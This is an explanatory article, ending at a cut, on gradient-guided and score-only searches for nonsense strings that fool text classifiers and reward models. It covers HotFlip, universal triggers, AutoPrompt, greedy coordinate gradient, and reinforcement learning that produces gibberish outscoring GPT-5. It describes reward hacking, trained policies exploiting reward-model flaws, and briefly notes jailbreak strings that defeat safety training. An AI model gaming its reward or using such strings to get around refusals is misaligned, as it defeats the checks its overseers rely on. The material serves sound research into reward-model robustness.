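# Searching for nonsense text that text classifiers and reward models score highly

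## Background: fixed scorers and the text that fools them

A text classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts text into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. A reward model is trained on the preferences of people or other AI systems to rate responses to prompts. Developers use it to train chatbots to produce responses that it rates highly. Both models take in text and return a number, which is the probability of a category for a classifier and a reward on an open-ended scale for a reward model. Here, "scorer" means either model after training has ended, when its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, no longer change.

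Some nonsense strings make a scorer give extreme scores. Three unrelated words in front of a positive film review can make a classifier label it negative, and a page of code fragments and scraps of several languages can receive a higher reward than a careful answer. People do not write such strings. Researchers find them with a search that swaps words and word pieces and keeps the swaps that raise the score. The same search can produce quite different strings depending on where it starts, and researchers disagree about how to interpret this variety.

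### From text to a number

Before a scorer processes a text, software splits it into tokens. Each token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and may be a word, part of a word or a single character. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied reward models with vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens (those built on Meta's Llama 3) or about 256,000 (those built on Google's Gemma). A search can use any token in these vocabularies, including emoji, runs of blank space, bits of computer code, and control markers that ordinary users never type.

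The model stores a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the token's embedding. A text of 20 tokens therefore enters the network as 20 vectors. The network's layers then mix information between positions, so the vector at the end of a sentence comes to depend on the words before it.

Unlike a reward model, a classifier ends by turning its raw values, one per category, into probabilities that add up to 1. It exponentiates each value and divides it by the sum of the exponentiated values. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) trained such a classifier on 120,000 news items in four categories. It gave a sentence about the hundredth birthday of the South African township of Soweto a 57% probability of being world news. When they changed "mood" to "mooP" in that sentence, the classifier switched to science and technology, at 95%.

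Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, called the base model. They attach a linear head, a list of weights *w* that turns one vector *h* into one number, *w·h*. In the default design described by Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, *h* is the vector at the final token of the response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all other positions. The model therefore rates even a 2,000-token answer from one vector at one position, and any string that moves this vector far enough in the direction of *w* earns a high reward.

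Every step from the embeddings to the score is smooth arithmetic, so one can compute a gradient, which gives, for each number in each embedding, the rate at which the score would rise if that number rose slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights on fixed text, but a search keeps the weights fixed and changes the text instead. Tokens are discrete, as Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, so a small step away from one token's embedding generally lands on a point that doesn't correspond to any token. The search can therefore use the gradient only to estimate which whole-token swaps might raise the score.

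### Learning a reward from pairs

People find it hard to say whether an answer deserves a 6 or a 7, and easier to say which of two answers is better. Reward models therefore learn from pairs. Each training example has a prompt, a response that the annotator chose and a response that the annotator rejected. The link between rewards and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If the two responses have rewards r_c and r_r, the probability that a judge picks the first is

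P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_c − r_r), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the loss that training tries to reduce is, for one pair,

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r).

Suppose a user asks how to get a wine stain out of a shirt. Response A gives workable steps, response B discusses the history of wine instead, and the annotator chooses A. If the reward model gives A a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the predicted probability that A wins is about 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the rewards were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training reduces the loss by raising A's reward and lowering B's. Once A's reward exceeds B's by 5, the loss is below 0.01 and this pair has almost no further influence on the weights.

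The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for the two responses in a training pair. Adding 100 to both rewards does not change it, as Lambert explains, so a reward of zero means nothing in itself and raw rewards from two models are not comparable. When Christian and colleagues had ten reward models rate single tokens as answers to the same question, the average ran from about −30 on one model to about +17 on another. The loss also has no term that fixes the score of text outside the training pairs, such as a string of code fragments.

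The σ in the formula is the same function that turns the output of a two-way classifier into a probability, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a reward model as a text classifier that evaluates the quality of a response. A search that works on classifiers needs little more than a new objective to work on reward models, or the reverse.

### A proxy with an answer for every string

A scorer is a proxy for something that is expensive to measure. Developers want a reward model to match the judgement of a careful reader, but they can only fit it to a limited sample of such judgements. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) attributes the failures of reward models to this limit, because the annotated examples do not cover the range of responses that a language model can produce. A scorer may agree with people very well on text like its training text. It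 also returns a value for any other text, because the arithmetic runs on any input, but that value is a by-product of the fitting. For example, a news classifier with four categories has to divide 100% probability among them even when the input is a random run of characters, since it has no category for text that is not news.

"Elsewhere" is nearly everything. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are 128,000 responses of one token, and Christian and colleagues could score every one. There are about 16 billion responses of two tokens and about 2 × 10^15 of three. At 20 tokens the count is 128,000^20, or roughly 10^102. (Different token sequences sometimes spell the same text, which lowers the number of distinct strings without affecting the point.)

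Strings that get extreme scores can be extremely rare and still exist in enormous numbers. If only one 20-token string in 10^50 got an extreme score from some model, there would be about 10^52 such strings. Yet someone testing a trillion random strings a second for the age of the universe would try about 4 × 10^29 and almost certainly never find one. This calculation does not prove that any real scorer has such strings, but it shows that finding none in random tests is weak evidence of safety against a guided search.

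Developers train a language model against this proxy by having the language model write responses, scoring them with the reward model, and updating the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert lists the results of taking this training too far: repeated text, switches of language, too many special characters, and rare tokens that the language model repeats because they happen to raise the reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the language model's output probabilities drift from those of the model it started as. Nonsense incurs a large penalty because the starting model would hardly ever have produced it. An ordinary training run may therefore never produce a string that an unrestricted search can find, but the protection against that string comes from the penalty rather than the reward model.

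### Three kinds of text that are easy to confuse

Scorers generally give low scores to random gibberish, which is made by drawing tokens at random from the vocabulary, even though it is unlike anything in their training data. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model that had ranked first on a public benchmark. Random token sequences averaged −3.42, compared with +17.48 for answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 and more than +33 for gibberish found by search.

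Nonsense found by an optimiser may look as meaningless to a reader as any other nonsense, but the optimiser selected it from a vast number of alternatives for its effect on one score. Such a string is an exploit, meaning a string or a pattern in strings that scores far higher than its quality or true label warrants. A trigger is an exploit that consists of a short token sequence, found by search, that someone adds to an input or submits as the response.

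Readable text can also exploit reward models, which are known to overrate long answers and answers that flatter the user. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained language models on competition mathematics using only the ratings of process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The ratings rose above 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. The researchers attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to style. A hurried human marker might have made some of the same mistakes. Reward models can also learn to favour flattery directly from annotators, who, as Lambert observes, may prefer a supportive answer to an accurate one. Gibberish is different because annotators are very unlikely to have preferred a page of code fragments to an answer. A high reward for such a page must therefore come from either the way models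 generalise or the particular weights of one model.

Some responses fall between readable text and nonsense. Bukharin and colleagues found that well-regarded reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation, and to otherwise readable responses with random text in the middle.

### From HotFlip to reward models

HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues posted in December 2017 and published in 2018, used the gradient to pick the most damaging changes of letters or words in a given text. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues searched for a universal trigger, one token sequence that works on most inputs of a dataset. They found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them. *AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of search to find added words that would help a language model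 classify reviews correctly. The best string for one model, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", gave 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a sensible hand-written phrase. In 2023 Zou and colleagues introduced a stronger search, greedy coordinate gradient, and found strings that got several safety-trained language models to comply with requests they normally refuse. In 2025 Christian and colleagues adapted greedy coordinate gradient to reward models, and Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to write responses that one reward model overrates. In 2026 Tiwari and colleagues ran gradient searches on process reward models, and Zhang and colleagues showed that a search can find high-scoring gibberish using only the scores, without gradients.

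### Shared weakness or accident

When a search on one model turns up many unrelated strings, they may reflect weaknesses that other models also have or accidents of that model. An exploit is shared if it also works on other models trained for the same purpose, and idiosyncratic if it works only on the model searched. Some exploits may fall between the two. For example, a string might work on every reward model built from one base model and on no others.

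The most direct evidence on this comes from restarts and transfer. A restart is a new run of the same search from a different starting string or random seed. Transfer is the success of a string on a model it was not optimised for, which differs from generalisation to new inputs. For example, a universal trigger that works on thousands of unseen reviews has generalised widely, but if the same classifier scored all of them, the trigger has not yet transferred to another model.

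The earlier arithmetic shows why the number of exploit strings alone cannot establish whether they are accidents of one model or the result of weaknesses shared between models. Suppose two models each have one exploit in every 10^50 strings, and the two sets of exploits are independent. Each model still has about 10^52 exploits, more than any series of restarts could exhaust, and a string found on the first would work on the second with a probability of one in 10^50. A search on one model could therefore keep finding new exploits if they were all accidents, or if they came from shared weaknesses that each admit a great many strings. Transfer between models distinguishes these cases better because, if random strings almost never succeed, a transfer rate of even a few per cent is far beyond coincidence and implies a common cause, such as overlapping training data or the same base model.

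When a language model is trained against a scorer, the choice of safeguards and repairs depends on whether nonsense text exploits an accidental flaw in that scorer or a weakness that other scorers share. A second, separately trained scorer can expose an accidental flaw in the first, but it will also give a high score to text that exploits a shared weakness. Retraining from a new random seed may remove accidental flaws and introduce new ones, while fixing a shared weakness requires different data or a different kind of model.

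## How gradient-guided token search works

Someone can fool an image classifier by repeatedly making each pixel slightly brighter or darker, in the direction given by the gradient. This does not work for text, because a small step away from one token's embedding rarely reaches another token's embedding.

One way around this is to move a token's embedding a short distance along the gradient anyway, then substitute the token whose embedding is nearest. Wallace and colleagues tried this on each trigger token while looking for universal triggers, but it converged more slowly than the HotFlip-based method they used for all their experiments. HotFlip considers only tokens in the vocabulary and uses the gradient to predict how each available swap would change the score. The universal-trigger search, AutoPrompt and greedy coordinate gradient all start with this prediction.

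### Estimating the gain from a swap

Suppose the token at one position has the embedding *e*, and the search is considering a replacement with the embedding *e′*. Write *s* for the score and ∇ for the gradient of *s* with respect to the embedding at that position, computed on the current text. The first-order estimate of the gain is

s(e′) − s(e) ≈ (e′ − e)·∇.

The difference *e′* − *e* is the move from the old token to the new one. The dot product of this move and the gradient is large when the move is long and points in a direction that raises the score. A search that lowers a loss uses the same formula with the gradient of the loss and looks for the most negative value.

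Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the estimate for single characters. They represented each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is. Replacing character *a* with character *b* changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss *J* is ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a, which is equivalent to the embedding formula. They treated an insertion or deletion as a series of replacements, because it shifts every later character in the word by one place.

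One forward pass, which computes the text's score, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough to estimate the score after every possible single-token swap. Computing those scores exactly would take one forward pass per swap, or about 2.56 million passes for a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search to combine several changes. The search keeps a small number of the best partly edited texts, adds one more change to each, and keeps only the best again. They recomputed the gradient after each change and ranked the edited texts by the sum of the estimated gains. With ten texts in the beam and a limit of 10% on the characters it could change, the search changed an average of 4.18% of them to make the news classifier fail.

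HotFlip aims to alter text without changing its meaning. When it was extended from characters to whole words in film reviews, it allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech. Under these rules it fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labeled correctly. The searches that produce nonsense drop such rules and allow any token in any position.

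### A worked example

A scorer with a single token position and embeddings of only two numbers is enough to show where the estimate goes wrong. Let the score be

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ − x₁²/2,

and let the current token sit at (0, 0), where the score is 0. The gradient is (2 − x₁, 1), which equals (2, 1) at the current token. The vocabulary has three other tokens.

| Candidate | Predicted gain | True gain |
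|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3×2 + 0×1 = 6 | 6 + 0 − 4.5 = 1.5 |
| (1, 2) | 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 | 2 + 2 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −1×2 + 1×1 = −1 | −2 + 1 − 0.5 = −1.5 |

A search that used only the estimate would choose (3, 0) and gain 1.5. If it also computed the actual scores of the two candidates with the best estimates, it would choose (1, 2) and gain 3.5.

The estimate assumes the score has a constant slope and leaves out the curved term, −x₁²/2. That term lowers the score by 4.5 points for a move of 3 along x₁ but by only 0.5 for a move of 1. Long moves also tend to have the largest predicted gains, because the formula multiplies the slope by the distance. The top-ranked candidates therefore often have the least reliable estimates, so a search has to check them with real forward passes.

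The gradient was still useful, since it correctly ranked (−1, 1) last. With a real vocabulary, a search can use the gradient to narrow more than 100,000 candidates to a few hundred, a small enough number to score exactly.

The example also shows why stepping along the gradient and rounding to the nearest token can stall. Half a step from (0, 0) leads to (1, 0.5). The nearest token is still (0, 0), about 1.12 away, compared with 1.5 for (1, 2), so the method would round back to its starting token and make no progress.

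After a swap to (1, 2), the gradient is (1, 1). The predicted gain is 0 for (3, 0) and −3 for each of the other two tokens, so no further swap is predicted to raise the score. In this small vocabulary (1, 2) is the best token, but in a long string the search can also reach a point that no single swap improves, even though some combination of two or three swaps would.

### Universal triggers

HotFlip edits one text at a time, whereas a universal trigger has to work on most of a dataset. Wallace and colleagues therefore looked for the trigger *a* that minimises

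the average, over inputs t, of L(target label, f(a, t)).

Here f(a, t) is the classifier's output for the trigger followed by the input, and *L* is a loss that falls as the classifier gives the target label a higher probability. To make positive film reviews look negative, the search used positive reviews as inputs and "negative" as the target label.

For a three-word trigger, the search starts from "the the the". It places these words in front of a batch of reviews, runs the classifier, and averages the gradient at each trigger position over the batch. Averaging favours swaps that push the batch as a whole towards "negative", since a swap that pushes one review that way may push another away. The search then uses the HotFlip estimate to rank the whole vocabulary for each position. This takes one dot product per token, which is less computation than a forward pass.

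Next, the search works through the trigger from left to right. At the first position, it tries the 20 tokens with the best estimates, computes the actual loss on the batch for each, and keeps the best. It does the same at the second and third positions, then repeats the process with fresh batches until the trigger stops changing. A wider beam would carry several versions of the trigger from one position to the next instead of one.

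Wallace and colleagues varied both the number of candidates tried at each position and the beam width. When they attacked a film-review classifier with five trigger words, trying more candidates greatly improved the results. A wider beam made attacks on classifiers little or no more successful, although it helped considerably against models that answer questions about a passage. For classifiers, most of the benefit therefore came from checking the gradient's suggestions, as expected from the worked example.

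The person running the search also has to choose the trigger's length and which words it may contain. A single word cut accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%, but a longer trigger is easier to notice. If any word is allowed, the easiest way to make a negative review look positive is to add "amazing", which reveals nothing about the classifier. Wallace and colleagues used a published list of sentiment words to rule out such triggers, which is partly why the remaining ones look so odd.

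The method also needs a fixed embedding for every candidate. One of their classifiers used ELMo, which gives a word a different vector in each context, so they searched over characters instead, because ELMo's character vectors do not depend on context. The search started from "aaaa" and allowed only letters and punctuation.

The search can average gradients over models as well as inputs. Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradients of two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, which steers the search towards words that work on both models.

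### AutoPrompt

Shin and colleagues used a variant of this search to help a pretrained language model classify reviews, rather than to fool it. The model predicts a missing word, so they gave it a review, a few trigger tokens and a gap to fill. Certain words, such as "marvelous", stood for the positive class, and the probability of that class was the sum of the model's probabilities for those words in the gap. They searched for trigger tokens that raised the probability of the correct class.

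Every trigger position starts as a mask token, which this kind of model uses to mark a gap. At each step, the search picks the *k* tokens with the best estimates for one position. Shin and colleagues ranked them by *e′*·∇ alone, which gives the same order as (*e′* − *e*)·∇ because the current embedding *e* is the same for every candidate. The model then runs once with each of the *k* candidates, and the search keeps the one that gives the highest actual probability. For film reviews, the researchers tried *k* = 10 and *k* = 100.

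Wallace and colleagues' search also computes actual losses, but on the same batch that supplied the gradient, whereas AutoPrompt uses a second batch. A token can look good on one small set of reviews by luck, and checking it on other reviews makes the search less likely to keep such a token. AutoPrompt also tests the current trigger on held-out data after every iteration and returns the best trigger from the whole run, which may not be the last.

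Picking the candidates takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass, and checking them takes *k* more forward passes. The total compute grows when researchers don't know which settings will work and have to try several. For film reviews, Shin and colleagues' search over trigger lengths, values of *k* and sets of label words took two days on eight GPUs.

### Greedy coordinate gradient with a reward as its objective

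AutoPrompt considers one trigger position at a time. In greedy coordinate gradient, all positions compete at every step. Christian and colleagues adapted it to reward models by keeping the prompt fixed, treating the response as the string to search over, and making the reward the objective. One step of the adapted search has four parts:

1. Run the reward model on the prompt and the current response, and compute the gradient at every token of the response.
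2. For each position, list the *k* tokens with the best estimated gains.
3. Make a batch of copies of the response. In each copy, choose a position at random and replace its token with a random choice from that position's list.
4. Score every copy with a real forward pass, and make the best one the current response.

Christian and colleagues started from *nanoGCG*, Gray Swan AI's public implementation of the algorithm. By default, it begins with a string of twenty x's. At each step, it uses the gradient to list 256 candidate tokens for each position, then tests 512 copies of the string, each with one token swapped for a randomly drawn candidate. The Gemma-based reward model they searched has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a 20-token response has about 5.12 million possible single swaps. With the default settings, the gradient narrows these to 5,120, and each step tests about a tenth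 of those. Because the draw is random, two runs from the same starting string can take different paths.

The objective needs a small adjustment. Christian and colleagues used a squared-error loss on the reward, which has the form

L = (r − r\*)²,

where *r* is the reward for the current response and *r\** is a target. If the target lies far above any reward the model gives, lowering this loss means raising the reward. If it lies far below, the search looks for the worst response instead. The gradient of the loss is 2(r − r\*) times the gradient of the reward. That factor is the same for every candidate, so the squared error ranks swaps exactly as the reward itself would.

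*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) uses the same algorithm with a different objective. It searches for tokens that make a language model likely to begin its response with a chosen phrase, which serves as a watermark for later identifying the review as written by a model.

The algorithm swaps tokens but never adds or removes them, so the result has as many tokens as the starting string. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) notes that the starting string is otherwise arbitrary. Christian and colleagues started from rows of x's and from ordinary sentences. In one search for a very bad answer to "What is the best thing ever?", they started from a row of words that the same model scores highly, including "LOVE", "felicity" and "bliss".

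When strings are short, the search can alternate between two of them. Each step ends by adopting the best new copy without checking whether it scores higher than the response it replaces. This lets the search leave a response that no single swap improves, but because the search keeps no record of past strings, it may return to that response at the next step. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) call this a self-loop in *Faster-GCG*.

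The problem is worse for short strings because each listed swap is more likely to be drawn. By default, the search lists 256 swaps for each position and makes 512 random draws from the combined lists. A two-token response has 512 listed swaps, so if the search has just left a good response and the swap back is listed, it has about a 63% chance of being drawn. For a 20-token response, there are 5,120 listed swaps and the chance falls to about 10%. Christian and colleagues adopted the modifications that Li and colleagues proposed and found them especially important for responses of two to five tokens. Recording the strings already tried and skipping them is enough to break a loop.

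### Mixtures of tokens

All these methods keep a single token at each position throughout the search. Tiwari and colleagues instead let each position hold a mixture of tokens, and forced each mixture towards a single token as the search went on. In such a relaxation, each position *i* has a probability p_{i,v} for every token *v*, and the scorer receives, for that position, the average of the token embeddings weighted by these probabilities. The probabilities can change by small amounts, so the search can use ordinary gradient steps.

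The danger is that a mixture can score well when none of its ingredients does. In the worked example, an equal mixture of (3, 0) and (−1, 1) sits at (1, 0.5) and scores 2.0, although the two tokens score 1.5 and −1.5. Nobody can type that mixture. Tiwari and colleagues therefore maximised the average reward minus a penalty, λΩ, where

Ω = −Σᵢ Σᵥ p_{i,v} log p_{i,v}.

The entropy is zero when every position has all its probability on one token, and grows as the probability spreads out. The weight λ rose from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 iterations.

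A position that spreads its probability evenly over 128,000 tokens has an entropy of about 11.8, so 100 such positions have a total entropy of about 1,180. Under that schedule, the penalty for this would be 0.12 at the start, which is small beside a reward that can reach 1, so the search can explore freely. At the end, the penalty would be 118. Even a 50/50 split between two tokens at each position would then incur a penalty of about 6.9, far more than the maximum reward.

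Tiwari and colleagues also used the Gumbel-Softmax method, which adds random noise to the token probabilities before forming the mixture. The noise makes the search try different mixtures that are each close to a single token, while the calculation stays smooth enough to compute gradients.

They also ran a version of the search that could choose any vector, not just the embedding of a real token. On a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model from Skywork, appending one such vector to each flawed solution in a batch raised the average reward substantially. When they required a real token, the best single one raised the average only from 0.237 to 0.289. A scorer can therefore be very sensitive to changes in embedding space that text of the same length cannot produce, so results from unrestricted vectors overstate how much someone could raise the score with real text.

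The search has to place its tokens where they can affect the score. For the Skywork models, Tiwari and colleagues put the tokens after the solution. They also tested a model from Alibaba's Qwen family that identifies the first wrong step. Tokens added after that step could not affect the result, so for this model the team put the tokens between the question and the solution.

### Scoring every token

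Responses of one token don't require a search, because every possible response can be scored. Christian and colleagues scored every token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and sorted the results by reward. They compare this to a programmer's advice to test mathematical functions on all four billion values of a common number format, since a computer can get through them.

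The result is a complete ranking of single tokens, so if "LOVE" comes first on one model, no other single token scores higher for that prompt. A gradient search can't guarantee that it has found the best string, because there may be a better one it didn't try. The complete ranking also includes the middle and bottom of the distribution, which a search for the maximum doesn't cover.

At 1,000 responses a second, ranking every possible response from a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens takes a little over four minutes for one-token responses and about two years for two-token responses. Greedy coordinate gradient, run for nanoGCG's default of 250 steps, scores at most 128,000 responses, whatever their length. Ranking every single-token response on a model built on Llama 3 requires scoring about the same number.

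### Searching from scores alone

Gradient searches need access to the scorer's weights. When only the scores are available, a simple alternative is to try random changes and keep the ones that help. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared HotFlip with an attacker of this kind, which tried random character changes on the news classifier and succeeded much less often than HotFlip.

Reinforcement learning uses the scores more efficiently, by training a language model to write the strings. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write eight responses to each prompt and scored them with the reward model. They then calculated each response's advantage by subtracting the average of the eight scores from its score and dividing the result by their standard deviation. If seven responses score −18 and one scores −10, the average is −17 and the standard deviation is about 2.65, so the better response has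 an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. Training makes the tokens of the better response more likely and the tokens of the others less likely. The method needs only the scores of finished responses, not information about how the reward model computed them.

A language model normally writes readable text, and training on rewards does not necessarily change that. Tiwari and colleagues also trained a language model against process reward models, and it continued to write natural language. To produce gibberish, Zhang and colleagues passed the language model's output through a fixed code before the reward model scored it. In one version, the code replaced each token with another according to a random reshuffling of the vocabulary. In another, they took the token numbers written by a Qwen model and looked them up in the vocabulary of a Llama-based reward model, where the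 same numbers stand for different word pieces. The language model learned to write fluent sentences that the code turned into high-scoring nonsense.

The reshuffling alone achieved little. Before training, the coded responses scored −18.15 on average, and only about 1% beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The rise came from the training. Zhang and colleagues turned off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model and used 10,000 prompts from real conversations. Each batch of 64 prompts required scoring 512 responses of up to 2,048 tokens.

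Reinforcement learning produces a language model that can write new high-scoring gibberish for prompts it has not seen, whereas greedy coordinate gradient produces one string for one prompt. The disadvantage of reinforcement learning is that each response yields only one number, while a backward pass through a scorer estimates the effect of millions of possible token swaps.

### Strings that do not survive as text

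Gradient searches work with token IDs, but people and most software exchange text. To use the result of a search, a program converts the tokens to text, which a tokeniser later splits into tokens again. The new token sequence may differ from the one the search found.

Converting the search's tokens to text and tokenising that text again can produce different tokens. Suppose a vocabulary contains "un", "happy" and "unhappy", and the search places "un" directly before "happy". The text reads "unhappy", which the tokeniser may turn into a single token. The scorer then receives one embedding instead of two, every later token moves one position earlier, and the score may be quite different. Nonsense is especially prone to this because the search can put any tokens side by side, including pairs that the tokeniser would never produce from text.

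Researchers guard against this problem at different points. Wallace and colleagues converted the trigger to text after each swap, then split it into tokens again before continuing. They found that with triggers of three to six word pieces, changes in the splitting rarely affected the search. By default, Gray Swan AI's code discards any candidate whose tokens change when it is converted to text and back. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by sending the reward model text, so every reward in training was for a string that someone could submit. A search over mixtures of tokens produces no text to check until each mixture has become a single token.

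Christian and colleagues warn that some strings printed in their paper may not exactly match the tokens they found, because of how typesetting handles blank space and non-Latin characters. If someone copied such a string from the page and got a lower reward, that would not show that the original result was wrong.

The same problem affects tests on a second model. If the two models have different vocabularies, the string has to be transferred as text, which the second model will split into its own tokens. To tell whether the string failed to transfer or was damaged in conversion, a researcher can first score the text version on the original model. If that version no longer scores highly, a low score on the second model is little evidence about whether the two models share a weakness.

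## What searches have found in reward models

Christian and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient to search for the responses to "What is the best thing ever?" that get the highest and lowest rewards from a reward model with 2 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma 2. In January 2025, this reward model was the best of its size on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models.

| Starting string | What the search found | Reward |
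|---|---|---|
| A row of x's | "Ultimate answer & undervalued: \*\* authentic Love.\*\* Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" | +9.680 |
| Three sentences explaining that there is no objectively best thing | "Perception disqualified no universal best thing ever", ending in "ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss" | +9.336 |
| Twelve positive words, such as "LOVE" and "bliss" | Code fragments, including "pymysql" and "SBATCH" | −16.250 |
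| A row of x's | Code fragments, including "jlabel" and "multirow" | −16.969 |

The two high-scoring responses are ungrammatical, but they are full of positive words and loosely answer the question. One names love, and the other makes the familiar point that there is no universal best thing. Christian and colleagues think a language model trained against the reward model would probably write more grammatically, because the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point helps keep it fluent.

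Both winners also contain pairs of asterisks, which mark bold text in the markup that many chatbots use. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the best single-token answer, "LOVE", scored about +4.6. A search over slightly longer responses found "LOVE" between two pairs of asterisks, which scored +9.0. The gain of about 4.5 points is more than three times the standard deviation of this model's single-token rewards. The model may have learned to reward bold key words from the responses that annotators preferred, but Christian and colleagues warn that poor documentation of training data makes such explanations hard to check.

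Searches on the opposite question, "What is the worst thing ever?", gave similar strings. The highest-scoring response got +7.7, and code fragments again scored lowest, at about −16. Responses that called the question subjective scored well on both prompts. One of the top responses, at +7.5, ends with "This famous response WINS!". In shorter searches, the name of a religious group appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both positive and negative questions. Christian and colleagues suggest that training reward models to avoid harmful text may have caused this, because the names of such groups appear so often in the examples that annotators reject.

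These scores are less clearly mistakes. A developer would want code fragments to get a very low reward, and a mangled sentence about love is a poor answer but still has meaning. Testing whether a reward model prefers nonsense to good answers requires scoring good answers to the same prompts.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues made that comparison on two 8-billion-parameter reward models from Skywork, one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other on Alibaba's Qwen3. As the previous section explained, they used only the reward models' scores to train a language model whose output passed through a fixed code.

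A language model hardly ever writes gibberish, so without the code, training on rewards would rarely have any gibberish to reinforce. If the code turns "the" into "Concat", for example, the reward model receives "Concat" wherever the language model wrote "the", and the language model can change its reward by using "the" more or less often. The code is the same for every prompt and throughout training, so word choices that raise the reward on one prompt can also raise it on others.

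Zhang and colleagues then collected eight responses to each of 100 new prompts and compared every response with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Response | Llama-based model: mean reward | Share beating GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: mean reward | Share beating GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | n/a | +8.12 | n/a |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attack using another model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
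| Attack using a reshuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

On the Llama-based model, all 800 responses from the reshuffled-vocabulary attack scored higher than GPT-5's answers. Their scores also varied little, and the lowest of the eight for each prompt averaged +42.78, only a point below the overall mean. Responses from the weaker attack scored an average of 16 points higher than GPT-5's. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 16-point gap gives GPT-5's answer about a one in ten million chance of being preferred.

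The margins were smaller on the Qwen-based model. The reshuffled-vocabulary attack won 743 of 800 comparisons, and on six of the 100 prompts none of its eight responses beat GPT-5.

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack on the Llama-based model produced repeated strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with scraps of several languages. This response scored +43.75, against +30.63 for GPT-5's story. Christian and colleagues' searches had found similar programming fragments at the very bottom of the scale. The two results are compatible, since they come from different reward models and the responses differed in length by a factor of about a hundred, but they mean that one can't assume reward models in general penalise stray code.

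### Random nonsense scores low

Each random response in Zhang and colleagues' test was 2,048 tokens long, and on the Llama-based model none outscored GPT-5. That alone would be weak evidence that random sampling can't match GPT-5, but the random scores also varied little. The best and worst of the eight random responses to a prompt differed by less than two points on average, while GPT-5's mean score was about 21 points above the random mean. More random strings would be very unlikely to close that gap.

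Putting fluent text through the code does not close it either. Before training, the reshuffled responses scored well below the purely random ones. The reason is unclear, but the two kinds of nonsense differ in how much they repeat tokens. Fluent text repeats its common words, so a reshuffled version repeats the tokens that replaced them, whereas random text has hardly any repetition.

In an earlier experiment, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*) scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The distribution of rewards had a single peak and a slightly longer tail on the high side. The researchers then ran a faster variant of greedy coordinate gradient for eight hours on one GPU. The best string it found scored about 2.24, while text by Llama 2, an ordinary chatbot, averaged 0.33.

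Kwa and colleagues wanted to know whether rare strings with huge rewards could defeat the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If such strings exist and are not too improbable, a language model can gain a lot of reward by producing them occasionally, while hardly drifting at all. The strings they found would not achieve this. If Llama 2 gave the best one in 1% of its responses, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, while its output probabilities would diverge from the starting model's by about 13 nats, a large drift for so small a gain.

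Zhang and colleagues found far larger gains than Kwa and colleagues had two years earlier. Kwa and colleagues searched strings of 133 tokens on a different reward model and considered only three candidate tokens per position, compared with nanoGCG's default of 256, so the larger gains do not show that reward models have become easier to fool.

### The last 256 tokens

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether pieces of a high-scoring string score well by themselves. They took responses from the attack on the Llama-based model that used another model's vocabulary, cut them off at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the shortened versions. The average reward was negative for the shortest pieces and fluctuated at low positive values for longer ones. It was still only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, but above +30 at the full 2,048.

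Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward depends on sequence length. They may be right, but truncating a response also changes its ending, and a reward model of the default design computes the reward from the vector at the final token. The model had also scored only complete responses during training, so it had not been trained to give truncated ones high rewards. Removing tokens from the beginning instead would be one way to separate these explanations, since it shortens the string but keeps its ending.

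In either case, the reward does not build up a little with each fragment of the string, so someone who tested only the first thousand tokens would conclude that the string was harmless.

### What a benchmark rank leaves out

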